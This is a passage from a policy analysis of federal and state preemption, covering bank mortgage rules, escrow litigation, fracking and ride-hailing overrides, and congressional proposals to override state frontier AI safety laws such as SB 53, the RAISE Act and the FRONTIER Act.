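|---|---|---|---|
| National banks | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Independent mortgage companies | 1.59 | 1.72 | 1.88 |

The national banks' figure rose by about half and the independents' by less than a fifth, which supports the explanation that the exemption loosened lending standards. The national banks still made fewer risky loans than the independents did.

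The effect mostly disappears for other loans. For adjustable-rate refinance loans it was about 1 percent in 2004 and zero in 2005 and 2006, and for home purchase loans the national banks did no worse than the independents. Ding and colleagues suggest that state laws were generally weaker on purchase loans, so an exemption from them mattered less. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the result for adjustable-rate refinance loans, which defaulted much more often than fixed-rate ones. The sample also left out loans that had ended before December 2006 and loans that banks kept on their own books. The study is therefore good evidence that the override made one kind of mortgage riskier, but not that it caused the foreclosure crisis.

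It may also have missed some of the harm, because lenders could change regulators. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the exemption, and national banks bought independent mortgage companies. In states with strong laws, federally exempt lenders made 16 percent of high-cost loans in 2004 and 46 percent in 2007. If a national bank bought a risky lender, that lender's loans counted as the bank's, so it is hard to tell looser standards from a change in who was lending.

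Di Maggio and Kermani (2015), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, studied the same exemption's effects on the wider economy by comparing counties where national banks had large and small market shares. Lending and house prices rose faster where the exemption had more force, then fell back. Delinquencies there were lower during the boom and higher in the bust. This helps explain why the damage was hard to see in 2004, when rising prices let struggling borrowers sell or refinance.

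Congress partly reversed the override in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Subsidiaries lost their exemption, and the OCC had to consider state consumer laws case by case instead of cancelling whole categories. As Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Supreme Court Directs Second Circuit to Perform a Barnett Bank Analysis* explains, the act adopted the test from a 1996 Supreme Court case, under which federal law preempts a state consumer finance law that prevents or significantly interferes with a national bank's exercise of its powers. Dodd-Frank also required lenders nationwide to check that borrowers could repay, a replacement for the state standards the OCC had displaced six years earlier.

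The meaning of "significantly interferes" was still open to dispute. Many homeowners pay property tax and insurance through an escrow account, which the bank holds until the bills come due. New York requires banks to pay at least 2 percent interest on that money, or $100 a year on an average balance of $5,000. Bank of America refused, and customers sued. In *Cantero v. Bank of America, N. A.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set aside a ruling for the bank without deciding whether New York's law was valid. It told the appeals court to compare that law with the state laws in the Supreme Court's earlier banking cases, which gives judges no clear test.

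Appeals courts have since disagreed. In 2025 the First Circuit ruled against a bank over Rhode Island's escrow law, and the Ninth Circuit ruled in favor of California's. Moore & Van Allen's *Irreconcilable Differences* contrasts the Rhode Island decision with the New York case. On May 5, 2026, the Second Circuit again held, over a dissent, that federal law preempts New York's requirement, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Second Circuit on Remand in Cantero* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that the judges weighed the nature and degree of the interference and decided that New York's law wasn't generally applicable.

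The OCC then returned to broad preemption. Its rules, effective June 18, 2026, let national banks decide whether to pay interest on escrow accounts. They declare New York's law and 13 similar state and territorial laws preempted (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *OCC Finalizes Escrow Rules to Further Strengthen Federal Preemption*, 2026). The Second Circuit had relied on the proposed rules, and the OCC cited the court's decision when it finished them, so the rules and the decision partly rest on each other. The agency was reviving the approach Congress had curtailed after the financial crisis, according to critics cited in Sanneh's *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court* (2026).

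Ten states sued the OCC in August over mortgage escrow interest preemption (Finkelstein 2026, *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*). In late October, the states and the OCC were still arguing over whether the case belonged in Portland, where the states had filed it (Law360, *States Rip OCC's 'Beltway-Centric' Bid To Move Escrow Suit*). The Supreme Court had meanwhile asked the Trump administration whether to hear the escrow cases (Law360, *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight*).

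## Why some overrides lasted and others did not

Congress's ban on internet access taxes has lasted 28 years. The exemption of national banks from state mortgage laws lasted about six years before Congress cut it back. Neither override put much in place of the rules it cancelled, so the lack of a replacement standard can't by itself explain why one lasted longer. The table compares these two overrides with 14 others from the fights over fracking, ride-hailing, broadband, cell towers and spam. "Supporters" means the organized groups that wanted the override.

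| Override | Target | Replacement standard | Supporters | Courts | How long it held, and status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas over Denton and other cities, fracking (2015) | Ban, plus conditions | Nothing new; existing state drilling rules | Oil and gas companies, mineral owners | No ruling on its validity | 11 years; in force |
| Colorado over Longmont and Fort Collins, fracking (2016 rulings) | Ban and five-year moratorium on fracking | State drilling rules | Industry association, state commission | State supreme court found preemption | 3 years; legislature reversed it |
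| Pennsylvania over town zoning, gas wells (2012) | Conditions | Statewide setbacks | Gas industry | State supreme court struck down key parts | 22 months; those parts void |
| New York over Dryden and Middlefield, gas wells (older statute) | Bans | State drilling rules | Gas company, landowners with leases | Highest state court read the statute narrowly | Never displaced the bans, which stand |
| California over Monterey County, oil wells (2023 ruling) | Ban | State approval of methods | Chevron, mineral owners | State supreme court found preemption | 17 months; legislature reversed it |
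| Texas over Austin and other cities, ride-hailing (2017) | Conditions | State permit, company background checks | Uber, Lyft, riders | No major ruling | 9 years; in force |
| California voters over cities, app-based drivers (2020) | Conditions | State minimum earnings | Uber, Lyft, delivery companies | State supreme court rejected a challenge | 6 years; in force |
| Washington over Seattle, ride-hailing (2022) | Conditions | Statewide pay and benefits | Uber, Lyft, Teamsters | No major ruling | 4 years; in force |
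| Minnesota over Minneapolis, ride-hailing (2024) | Conditions | Statewide pay | Uber, Lyft, drivers' association | No major ruling | 2½ years; in force |
| Tennessee and North Carolina over city broadband (1999, 2011) | Public service | None | Telephone and cable companies | Federal appeals court shielded both laws from the FCC | 27 and 15 years; in force |
| Colorado over city broadband (2005) | Public service | None | Telephone and cable companies | No major ruling | 18 years; legislature repealed it |
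| FCC over Tennessee's and North Carolina's broadband limits (2015) | State limits on a public service | None | Chattanooga, Wilson | Federal appeals court reversed it | 17 months; void |
| Congress and the FCC over cell tower rules (1996, 2018) | Conditions | Federal limits on delays, fees and refusals | Wireless companies | Federal courts upheld most of it | 30 and 8 years; in force |
| Congress over internet access taxes (1998) | Taxes | None | Internet companies | Courts have enforced it | 28 years; permanent |
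| Congress over California's spam law (2003) | Condition | Weaker federal rule | Advertisers | Courts read the states' exception narrowly | Nearly 23 years; in force |
| Bank regulator over state mortgage laws (2004) | Conditions | Weak federal rule | National banks | Supreme Court sided with the banks in 2007 | 6 years; Congress cut it back, and the regulator revived part of it in 2026 |

Nine of the 16 overrides are still in force. Courts stopped the ones in New York and Pennsylvania and the FCC's broadband order, each in less than two years. Lawmakers undid the other four after 17 months to 18 years. Once an override survives its first serious lawsuit, the main threat to it is political.

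Repeal is even rarer outside these industries. Bauer and Herpolsheimer tracked more than ten subjects from 2019 to 2024 and found that only two states reduced the number on which they preempted local governments. The average rose from three subjects per state to four. This count misses partial rollbacks, so it probably makes overrides look a little more stable than they are.

### Legal authority and outright bans

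Weak legal authority explains the early failures well. The FCC lost because Congress had never plainly given it power over a state's control of its own cities, New York's statute didn't mention zoning, and Pennsylvania's violated the state constitution. But strong legal authority isn't enough to make an override last. Colorado's supreme court unanimously upheld the state's override in 2016, and the legislature changed the law three years later.

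*State Government Preemption of Local Government Decisions Through the State Courts* covers 404 local governments that had to defend ordinances in state court between 1996 and 2017. According to a 2018 summary, it found no overall link between losing and having politics that differed from the state's, though the researchers had expected such places to lose more often. In states that had granted a lot of local autonomy, those places were less likely to lose, which suggests that home rule gives dissenting cities some protection. The data include only ordinances that someone sued over and a city chose to defend, so they can miss cases like Denton, which repealed its ban partly to avoid a ruling.

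Outright bans seem to provoke a fast response. Texas overrode Denton's fracking ban about six months after the vote. Bans are also easy for judges to strike down, because they completely prohibit something the state permits. Colorado cities had good reason to know this before Longmont voted. After a 1984 explosion in La Salle, voters in Greeley banned new drilling, and in 1992 the state supreme court held that state law preempted the ban, though not every local land-use rule. Huizar (2019) describes the case in *Repealing Preemption*, a paper for the Local Solutions Support Center, which campaigns against state overrides.

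New York's town bans are the exception, and they have stood for about 15 years. States also overrode Austin's driver checks, Minneapolis's pay rate and Chattanooga's plans to expand its internet service, none of which banned anything. Every ban in the table concerned oil or gas, so it's impossible to tell whether officials were reacting to the ban or protecting the industry. Of the four overrides aimed at bans, only Texas's still binds its cities.

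### Replacement standards and organized supporters

The legal scholar Diller (2020) uses "deregulatory preemption" for a state law that takes away city authority over a broad subject without setting statewide rules, and he considers such laws increasingly common. These overrides may be fragile, since the harm the local rules prevented can return. Mortgage lending fits this pattern, because defaults rose on one kind of loan after the bank regulator's exemption, and Congress eventually intervened.

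Yet some of the longest-lived overrides put nothing in place of what they blocked, including the ban on internet access taxes and Tennessee's limits on city broadband. Pennsylvania's drilling law included statewide setbacks and still failed. Whether people notice the gap probably matters more than whether there is one. People don't complain about a tax missing from their internet bill, and few notice a network their city never built, but mass defaults are much harder to miss.

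A replacement standard can also give people a reason to defend it. Washington's ride-hailing law gave drivers sick leave and workers' compensation, so their union has a reason to protect the law. More generally, SoRelle and Fullerton (2024) argue in *The policy feedback effects of preemption* that an override changes the resources of officials, interest groups and voters and how they understand the issue, which then shapes their political behavior. They illustrate this with federal preemption of state consumer finance laws and state preemption of local protections based on gender identity. Researchers could test this framework, but the two examples don't amount to a test.

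Ride-hailing best supports the idea that organized backers keep an override in place. The companies could mobilize riders, insurers wanted statewide terms, and no state has repealed its law. But organized backing was not enough in Colorado, where the oil industry had the money and organization to defeat a ballot measure in 2018 and still lost in the legislature the next spring.

Opponents can organize too, but it can take them a long time. Colorado used to share cigarette tax revenue only with local governments that didn't license or tax cigarette sellers. Health groups, officials and others started working on the problem around 2010, Huizar writes, and a repeal bill passed the House but not the Senate in 2015. The legislature repealed the penalty in 2019, after 12 local governments had adopted licenses anyway. Campaigners for local minimum wages needed only two years, but they had to accept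 a cap on how many local governments could set one, limits on how fast wages could rise, and state payments to some nursing homes. Huizar draws her lessons from campaigns that won, and her organization helped with the wage campaign, so the lessons are weaker evidence of why some campaigns win and others lose.

### Companies that can leave

Uber and Lyft left Austin and got their override a year later. In Minneapolis, their threat to leave was enough to get the legislature to step in. But drillers, who can't move the gas, got Texas to override Denton faster than the ride-hailing companies got it to override Austin. Cable companies, whose wires are in the ground, have kept limits on city broadband in place for decades without threatening to leave.

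The threat to leave also depends on the size of the market. New York City capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for drivers, and the companies stayed. Being able to leave seems to help a company get an override, and to affect its terms, when the service is popular and the city is small enough to give up for a while. It does little to explain which overrides last.

### A change in party control

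Colorado in 2019 comes close to an experiment on how party control affects overrides. In 2018, a bill to restore local minimum wages passed the House and failed in the Senate. That November, Democrats won the governorship and both chambers, and within months the state repealed its overrides on minimum wages and tobacco and rewrote its oil and gas law. The Economic Policy Institute's *Preemption Map Data* shows that the wage override began under a Republican governor and legislature in 1999 and ended under Democrats.

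The pattern is much weaker elsewhere. Democrats also took full control of Michigan in 2023, but two bills to undo the state's broad override of local labor rules failed that year. Colorado's broadband limit survived four years of full Democratic control. Republican legislatures have also given power back to local governments. Arkansas did so for broadband, and Tennessee repealed a ban on local affordable-housing requirements in 2024, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Updated EPI tracker shows more states obstructing progress on workers' rights*. In California, the same party ran the state when the court ruled on oil wells and when the legislature reversed the ruling.

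Repeal is rare under either party. Huizar counted repeal bills in 22 states in 2019, and only four of the bills passed, three of them in Colorado. Only Arizona and Colorado have undone an override of local wage or leave laws. Arizona's voters did it by ballot measure in 2006. When the state's legislature tried to block local leave rules ten years later, a court struck the law down because Arizona protects voter-approved measures from legislators. A new majority makes repeal possible, but supporters still need to have a bill and a campaign ready.

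### Which states override their cities

Political scientists have mostly studied which states adopt overrides rather than which overrides last. *State Preemption of Local Authority* (Fowler and Witt, 2019) covers state laws in 17 policy areas and finds that politics mattered more than institutions. Republican-controlled states were more likely to adopt overrides. Home rule, political culture and the professionalism of the legislature (roughly its pay, staff and time in session) were also related to how many a state had. *Explaining State Preemption of Local Laws* (Flavin and Shufeldt, 2020) covers 21 policies and also finds more overrides where Republicans held both chambers and the governorship.

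Goodman and Hatch (2023), in *Why States Preempt City Ordinances*, followed workers' rights laws from 1993 to 2018 because comparing states at one time can't easily show whether conservative legislatures cause overrides or just tend to govern the kinds of states that have them. More conservative legislatures were more likely to adopt an override, and so were states where either party held unified control. Goodman and Hatch measured legislators' ideology directly, which helps explain why some Republican legislatures override their cities far more than others do. Contrary to Fowler and Witt, they found no clear role for legislative professionalism.

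Goodman and Hatch conclude that changing a legislature's ideology is the most direct way to overturn these laws. But their evidence is about adoption, and Michigan's experience suggests that repeal may not work the same way in reverse.

Barber and Dynes surveyed municipal officials across the country for *City-State Ideological Incongruence and Municipal Preemption* (2023). Officials were more likely to report an override when their city was ideologically further from the state. Liberal cities drove this result, and they reported more overrides under both Democratic and Republican state governments. Conflict between Republican states and liberal cities therefore explains only part of the pattern. Liberal cities may also regulate more, which gives any state more to override.

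Self-reports have a weakness here because officials' views of an override depend on who imposed it. *Concede or Resist?* reports two survey experiments with more than 1,000 local officials. Officials were substantially more opposed to preemption when the other party ran the state government, and more willing to resist it, for instance by suing or refusing to comply. Mayors also rate their relations with the state worse when the parties differ, according to research cited in *Local Partisan Polarization* (2026). Some of the overrides reported in Barber and Dynes's survey may therefore partly reflect how officials felt about the state. The experiments also suggest that a change in the party in power can end a city's resistance without ending the override.

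Race may matter too. The Economic Policy Institute points to Alabama, where a legislature that was 75 percent white canceled a minimum wage increase in 2016 in Birmingham, a city that was 69 percent Black. Goodman and Hatch tested demographic explanations and didn't find them important, but a study of whole states could easily miss a conflict between one legislature and one city.

### Model bills

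Some legislators copy their overrides from model bills. The main source of business-friendly ones is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where companies and mostly Republican state legislators draft bills together. ALEC also promoted the model ride-hailing act, and the National Restaurant Association used ALEC to circulate a bill against local sick leave laws.

Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, worked from leaked ALEC records for 1995, when the group counted 231 enactments of its bills. He matched them to a survey of state legislators and ran a regression for count data on 49 states. (Kentucky's legislature didn't meet that year.) The median state enacted three ALEC bills. These are the model's predictions for states at the two ends of each scale:

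| Characteristic of legislators | ALEC bills at one end | ALEC bills at the other |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on policy work | 14 (least time) | 2 (most time) |
| Ideology | 8 (most conservative) | 3 (most liberal) |
| Main backers | 6 (business) | 3 (labor) |

Having a less professional legislature also made more difference in conservative states. Moving from the most to the least professional legislature added 11 bills in the most conservative state, but only three in the most liberal, an increase that could have been chance. Overworked legislators who already agreed with business were the most likely to use its bills. Wen found a similar pattern in ride-hailing laws two decades later.

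These numbers cover one year and all ALEC bills, not just overrides, and they come from a group with an interest in claiming success. Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) reports that journalists later found 10,000 bills copied from model legislation over eight years, of which 2,100 became law. After ALEC began promoting a model override of local minimum wages in the early 2010s, a dozen more states adopted one, bringing the total to 25, according to the National Employment Law Project's *Fighting Labor Policy Preemption That Undermines Local Power and the Democratic Process*. Republicans had also won many legislatures in 2010, so some of those laws would probably have passed without ALEC's model.

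Model bills do more to explain how overrides spread than how long they last. Colorado repealed its minimum wage override after 20 years, even though both of the law's sponsors had ties to ALEC, one as its national chairman.

### The cases nobody hears about

Sixteen cases are very few for judging six explanations, especially when the explanations overlap. Washington and Minnesota both set replacement standards, won drivers' support and had Democratic governments, so their laws can't show which of these mattered. Some cases are also too recent to count as lasting. Minnesota's override, for example, is newer than Colorado's fracking override was when Colorado's legislature ended it.

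The well-known fights are also a skewed sample. Lucas and Schreiber (2024), who are the mayor of Kansas City, Missouri, and his general counsel, call it "post-emption" when a state cancels a specific city law after the city has passed it. This happened to Denton, Austin and Minneapolis, and it makes news because someone visibly loses. Schragger, in *The Attack on American Cities*, likewise finds that legislatures have nearly always been reacting to particular cities. But some overrides come before any city has acted, such as bans on local guaranteed income programs in states where no city had tried one. Others get little attention. The U.S. Conference of Mayors (2023) counts 43 states that preempt local pesticide rules and 41 that limit local ride-hailing rules.

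Most proposed overrides never become law. By late May 2025, the Local Solutions Support Center had tracked 685 bills, of which 58 had passed and 24 were awaiting a governor's signature (*Abusive Preemption in 2025 State Legislative Sessions*, 2025). Even if governors signed all 24, only 12 percent of the bills would have become law by that point. The center's *2026 Mid-Session Trends in State Preemption* (2026) counted nearly 850 bills, about as many as in all of 2025. The center counts only bills it considers abusive, but a study that looks only at enacted laws will make overrides look easier to get than they are.

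Quiet compromises are even harder to count. A city may water down an ordinance after a private talk with state officials, leaving no override to study. Cities may also drop ideas because they expect to lose. But in a survey experiment on municipal broadband, reported in *The Influence of Threatened State Preemption on City Council Voting Behavior*, Corbridge (2017) found that a threat of preemption didn't significantly discourage elected city officials. That result may not hold when a city faces the cost of a real lawsuit.

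Most of the table also concerns states overriding their own cities. A new majority in a state legislature can often repeal an override in one session, but repealing a federal statute usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. That probably helps explain why the three overrides Congress passed have lasted between 22 and 30 years. The 60-vote requirement also makes federal overrides harder to pass.

The findings about Republican states don't fully apply to federal law either. *Both Democrats and Republicans care about 'states' rights'* (SoRelle and Walker, 2017) examined every federal law from 1990 to 2012 that limited state power. Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush each signed 64 of them, and the yearly average was about the same whichever party ran the House. But under a Democratic House, 57 percent of these laws set minimum standards that states could exceed, compared with 33 percent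 under a Republican one.

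## Congress and state AI safety laws

Since May 2025, members of Congress have made several proposals to override state AI laws, and none has become law. The first would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules in their place. The latest, from November 2026, would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal law does.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

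California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model, to the state within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report such risks, and companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

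California objects to Congress overriding its AI safety law, SB 53, but that law also stops the state's cities and counties from writing their own rules on how frontier AI developers manage catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

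For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's sales. These laws probably work more by getting companies to make public commitments than by punishing them.

### The ten-year moratorium and the defense bill

The House passed the moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025, by 215 votes to 214, as part of President Trump's budget bill. It would have covered most state and local laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions, including laws on matters other than safety, such as the use of AI in hiring.

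In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. That helped it qualify for the budget procedure, which needs only a simple majority. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on performers' voices and likenesses, which Tennessee had recently protected from AI imitation. Blackburn abandoned the deal almost immediately and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1 on July 1.

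The vote makes support for an override look weaker than it was. Once the deal had collapsed, senators who wanted a moratorium gained nothing by voting against the amendment, and even Cruz voted for it. Still, the opposition was unusually broad. That June, 260 state legislators from both parties and all 50 states had signed a letter against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors sent another. Passing the moratorium would also have meant Republicans in Congress taking power from Republican states as well as Democratic ones, whereas the Republican legislature in Texas took power from its own cities and counties when it cancelled Denton's ban.

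House Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to override state AI laws and sought to include the measure in the annual defense bill. They gave up in early December after objections from both parties, and about a week later Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws.

### A three-year freeze with federal rules attached

In June 2026 Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included a replacement standard, which would require developers with more than $500 million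 in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day.

The override was still broad. A document from Trahan's office listed two California laws as preempted, one in full and one in part. The first makes developers post summaries of their training data, and the second covers labeling of AI-generated content. The document described the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" but didn't explain how that differed from preempted.

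Safety groups objected immediately. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, but describes it as the best chance yet for significant federal action.

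### The FRONTIER Act and section 9(b)

Obernolte and Trahan came back on July 23 with a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which had three sponsors from each party. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties by tier, and a company in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the lower ones:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
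| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Hire a federally licensed organization for continuing assessments |

The annual auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, which a company with a weak framework could easily do. The licensed organization checks whether the framework is good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is hard to measure, and there is no agreed method for doing it.

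Fines under the FRONTIER Act could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable 90-day periods. In some respects these rules are stricter than the state laws they would displace. California, for example, counts a stolen model as a critical incident only if someone dies or gets hurt, a condition the FRONTIER Act does not include.

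In return, section 9(b) would bar states and localities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers related to disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. The override has no end date, while the one in the June draft would have expired after three years, but it covers much less. States could still pass laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. Rep. Trahan's office credited the narrower scope with winning over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the draft.

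The word "new" is ambiguous. It might mean duties that go beyond the federal ones, in which case the parts of SB 53 that match federal law could stay, or duties that states adopt after the act passes, in which case all of SB 53 could stay. The sponsors clearly didn't intend the second reading, since Rep. Trahan's office described the clause in July as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. But a judge might give the text more weight than a summary of it. New York's highest court let towns keep their fracking bans because a much older override hadn't mentioned zoning.

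The override would also protect more companies than the federal rules would cover, because Section 9 applies to anyone who builds an AI model. For example, a company that has trained a frontier model, earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years must now publish a safety framework under SB 53. It would fall below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold, so federal law wouldn't require a framework, and California could no longer require one either.

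That gap could grow, because the Commerce Department would be allowed to raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not to lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only another act of Congress could bring those models under the federal rules. Until then, states couldn't require frameworks, audits or incident reports.

Section 9 also has no delayed start, while large developers would have a year to publish frameworks and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. If the bill became law on March 1, New York could lose its incident reports that day, and the Commerce Department might not be ready to take them until August 28. A clause keeping state laws in force until the federal rules began would prevent this gap.

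Safety groups also noticed that the bill had dropped whistleblower protections. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, is more precise. It says that any member of the public, including an employee, could report incidents through the confidential channel, but that nothing would stop the company from firing the employee afterward. California's whistleblower protections probably fall outside the three areas in section 9, so they might survive. Most other states have nothing comparable for AI developers.

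The same essay calls displacing named state laws "a bold bet" when the federal version might not survive court review. If judges struck down the federal duties but left section 9 in place, developers would not have to follow either set of rules.

### One incident, four kinds of federal law

Suppose that at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, a developer covered by all these laws discovers a critical safety incident that doesn't put lives in immediate danger. New York gives the company 72 hours to report it and California gives it 15 days. To separate the effects of a ceiling and a floor, assume an invented federal deadline of seven days. (No bill contains that number.)

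| Federal law | Report to New York due | Report to California due | Report to Washington due |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | March 4 | March 16 | None |
| Moratorium on enforcing state AI laws | None | None | None |
| Ceiling of seven days (invented) | None | None | March 8 |
| Floor of seven days (invented) | March 4 | March 16 | March 8 |

Under the moratorium, the company could keep the incident secret. Under the ceiling, the federal government would receive a report four days later than New York would have, but eight days earlier than California would have. Whether the ceiling protects people better than existing laws therefore depends on the state. In states with no AI safety law, the ceiling would add a reporting requirement.

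With the floor, New York would keep its faster deadline. California could also keep its slower one, since a company can obey both laws, but California's deadline would no longer determine when a government first learned of an incident. The company would have to file three reports on the same incident, which is the patchwork that supporters of a ceiling complain about.

The FRONTIER Act's deadline is 72 hours, the same as New York's, so it wouldn't delay the first report even if it barred states from setting stricter rules. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal reports and could sue to enforce the federal rules, though their cases would pause if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violations. But New York would lose the power to change its rule. After a bad experience, for example, it couldn't shorten the deadline to 48 hours.

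### The Senate talks and the return of the floor

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees and had moved no further by early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By then members had introduced dozens of other AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

The most important rival was a Senate draft whose text was not public. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report of talks among Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat involved. Their bill would make developers of the most advanced models design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and a company could challenge the decision in court. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed over who should run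 the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

Blackburn also has a bill, whose full name refers to ending "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, it would require AI developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. Blackburn, who sank the moratorium, evidently doesn't oppose national rules on AI. In 2025 she objected to giving up state protections before Congress had written national ones.

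None of this advanced before the election. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but had no quick way to pass a law. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before November was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

Democrats then won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027. On November 19 Trahan released the new summary, in which section 9 had become a floor, and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. She had spent the summer defending a single national standard, and in June ARI had run advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose an override. The timing suggests the election result mattered, since a Democrat who expects to be in the majority has less need to offer Republicans a ceiling. The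 change may also reflect months of criticism from safety groups.

In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published on December 7, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Bills that haven't passed will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will run the committees that consider them but will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

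### One national rule or many state ones

Companies have a better case for uniform rules on AI than they did on fracking or ride-hailing. A driller can follow different rules in Denton and Fort Worth. An AI developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so one state's rule on training affects users in all the others. If New York adopted a very strict rule, companies might have to follow it nationwide, and voters in Ohio would have had no say in it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, has argued for one rulebook. Sponsors from both parties do the same in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork".

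Compliance costs are a weaker argument against the current laws. Their main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and one carefully written safety framework could probably satisfy all three states. Costs would rise if state laws began to conflict, for instance if one state required companies to publish test results that another required them to keep secret. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, argued that the bill would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape, but the three state laws mostly spare them already, so his concern applies more to laws that states might pass later.

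Sponsors also argue that clear federal rules would help the United States stay ahead of other countries. State laws that mainly require disclosure shouldn't slow research much, so this argument would be stronger against a state that made developers get permission before releasing a model. National security is a better reason for federal involvement. The federal government has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that Illinois doesn't, and it is more practical for the Commerce Department than for New York State to order a model suspended in all 50 states.

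The case for state power starts with Congress's inaction. California's law has been in force for 11 months, and no general federal law requires the same of AI developers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. If EPIC is right, residents of states with such laws keep their protections until Congress passes a law of its own.

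State laws have also given Congress provisions to draw on. The FRONTIER Act contains a 72-hour deadline like New York's and an annual outside audit like the one Illinois will require. State laws are less useful for testing whether such rules prevent disasters, because people in every state use the same models and a catastrophe in one state would probably reach the others. But they can show how well parts of a rule work in practice, including how many incidents companies report and whether auditors get the access they need.

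The 2025 moratorium would have reduced protection, as supporters of state power sometimes say of any federal ceiling. That claim is harder to defend for the July bill, which would have given people in the 47 other states rules that their own legislatures hadn't passed. The better objection is that a ceiling fixes the rules while the technology keeps changing, and Congress is slow to revise them.

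### Which precedents fit which bill

The 2025 moratorium most resembled the ban on internet access taxes, which also began as a temporary halt with no federal standard. But the tax ban let states keep the taxes they already had, which weakened the opposition. The AI moratorium would have stopped enforcement of existing laws, so states with such laws had reason to fight it. A future moratorium that exempted SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 might face less resistance, but it would also do much less for companies.

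The June draft's three-year freeze was as long as the first internet tax moratorium, which Congress extended repeatedly and then made permanent. Opponents therefore had good reason to doubt that an end date would protect the states. A serious AI accident during a freeze would be much harder to ignore than a missing tax, but Congress could still act late. Mortgage defaults were also harder to ignore, and Congress cut back banks' exemption from state lending laws only after the financial crisis.

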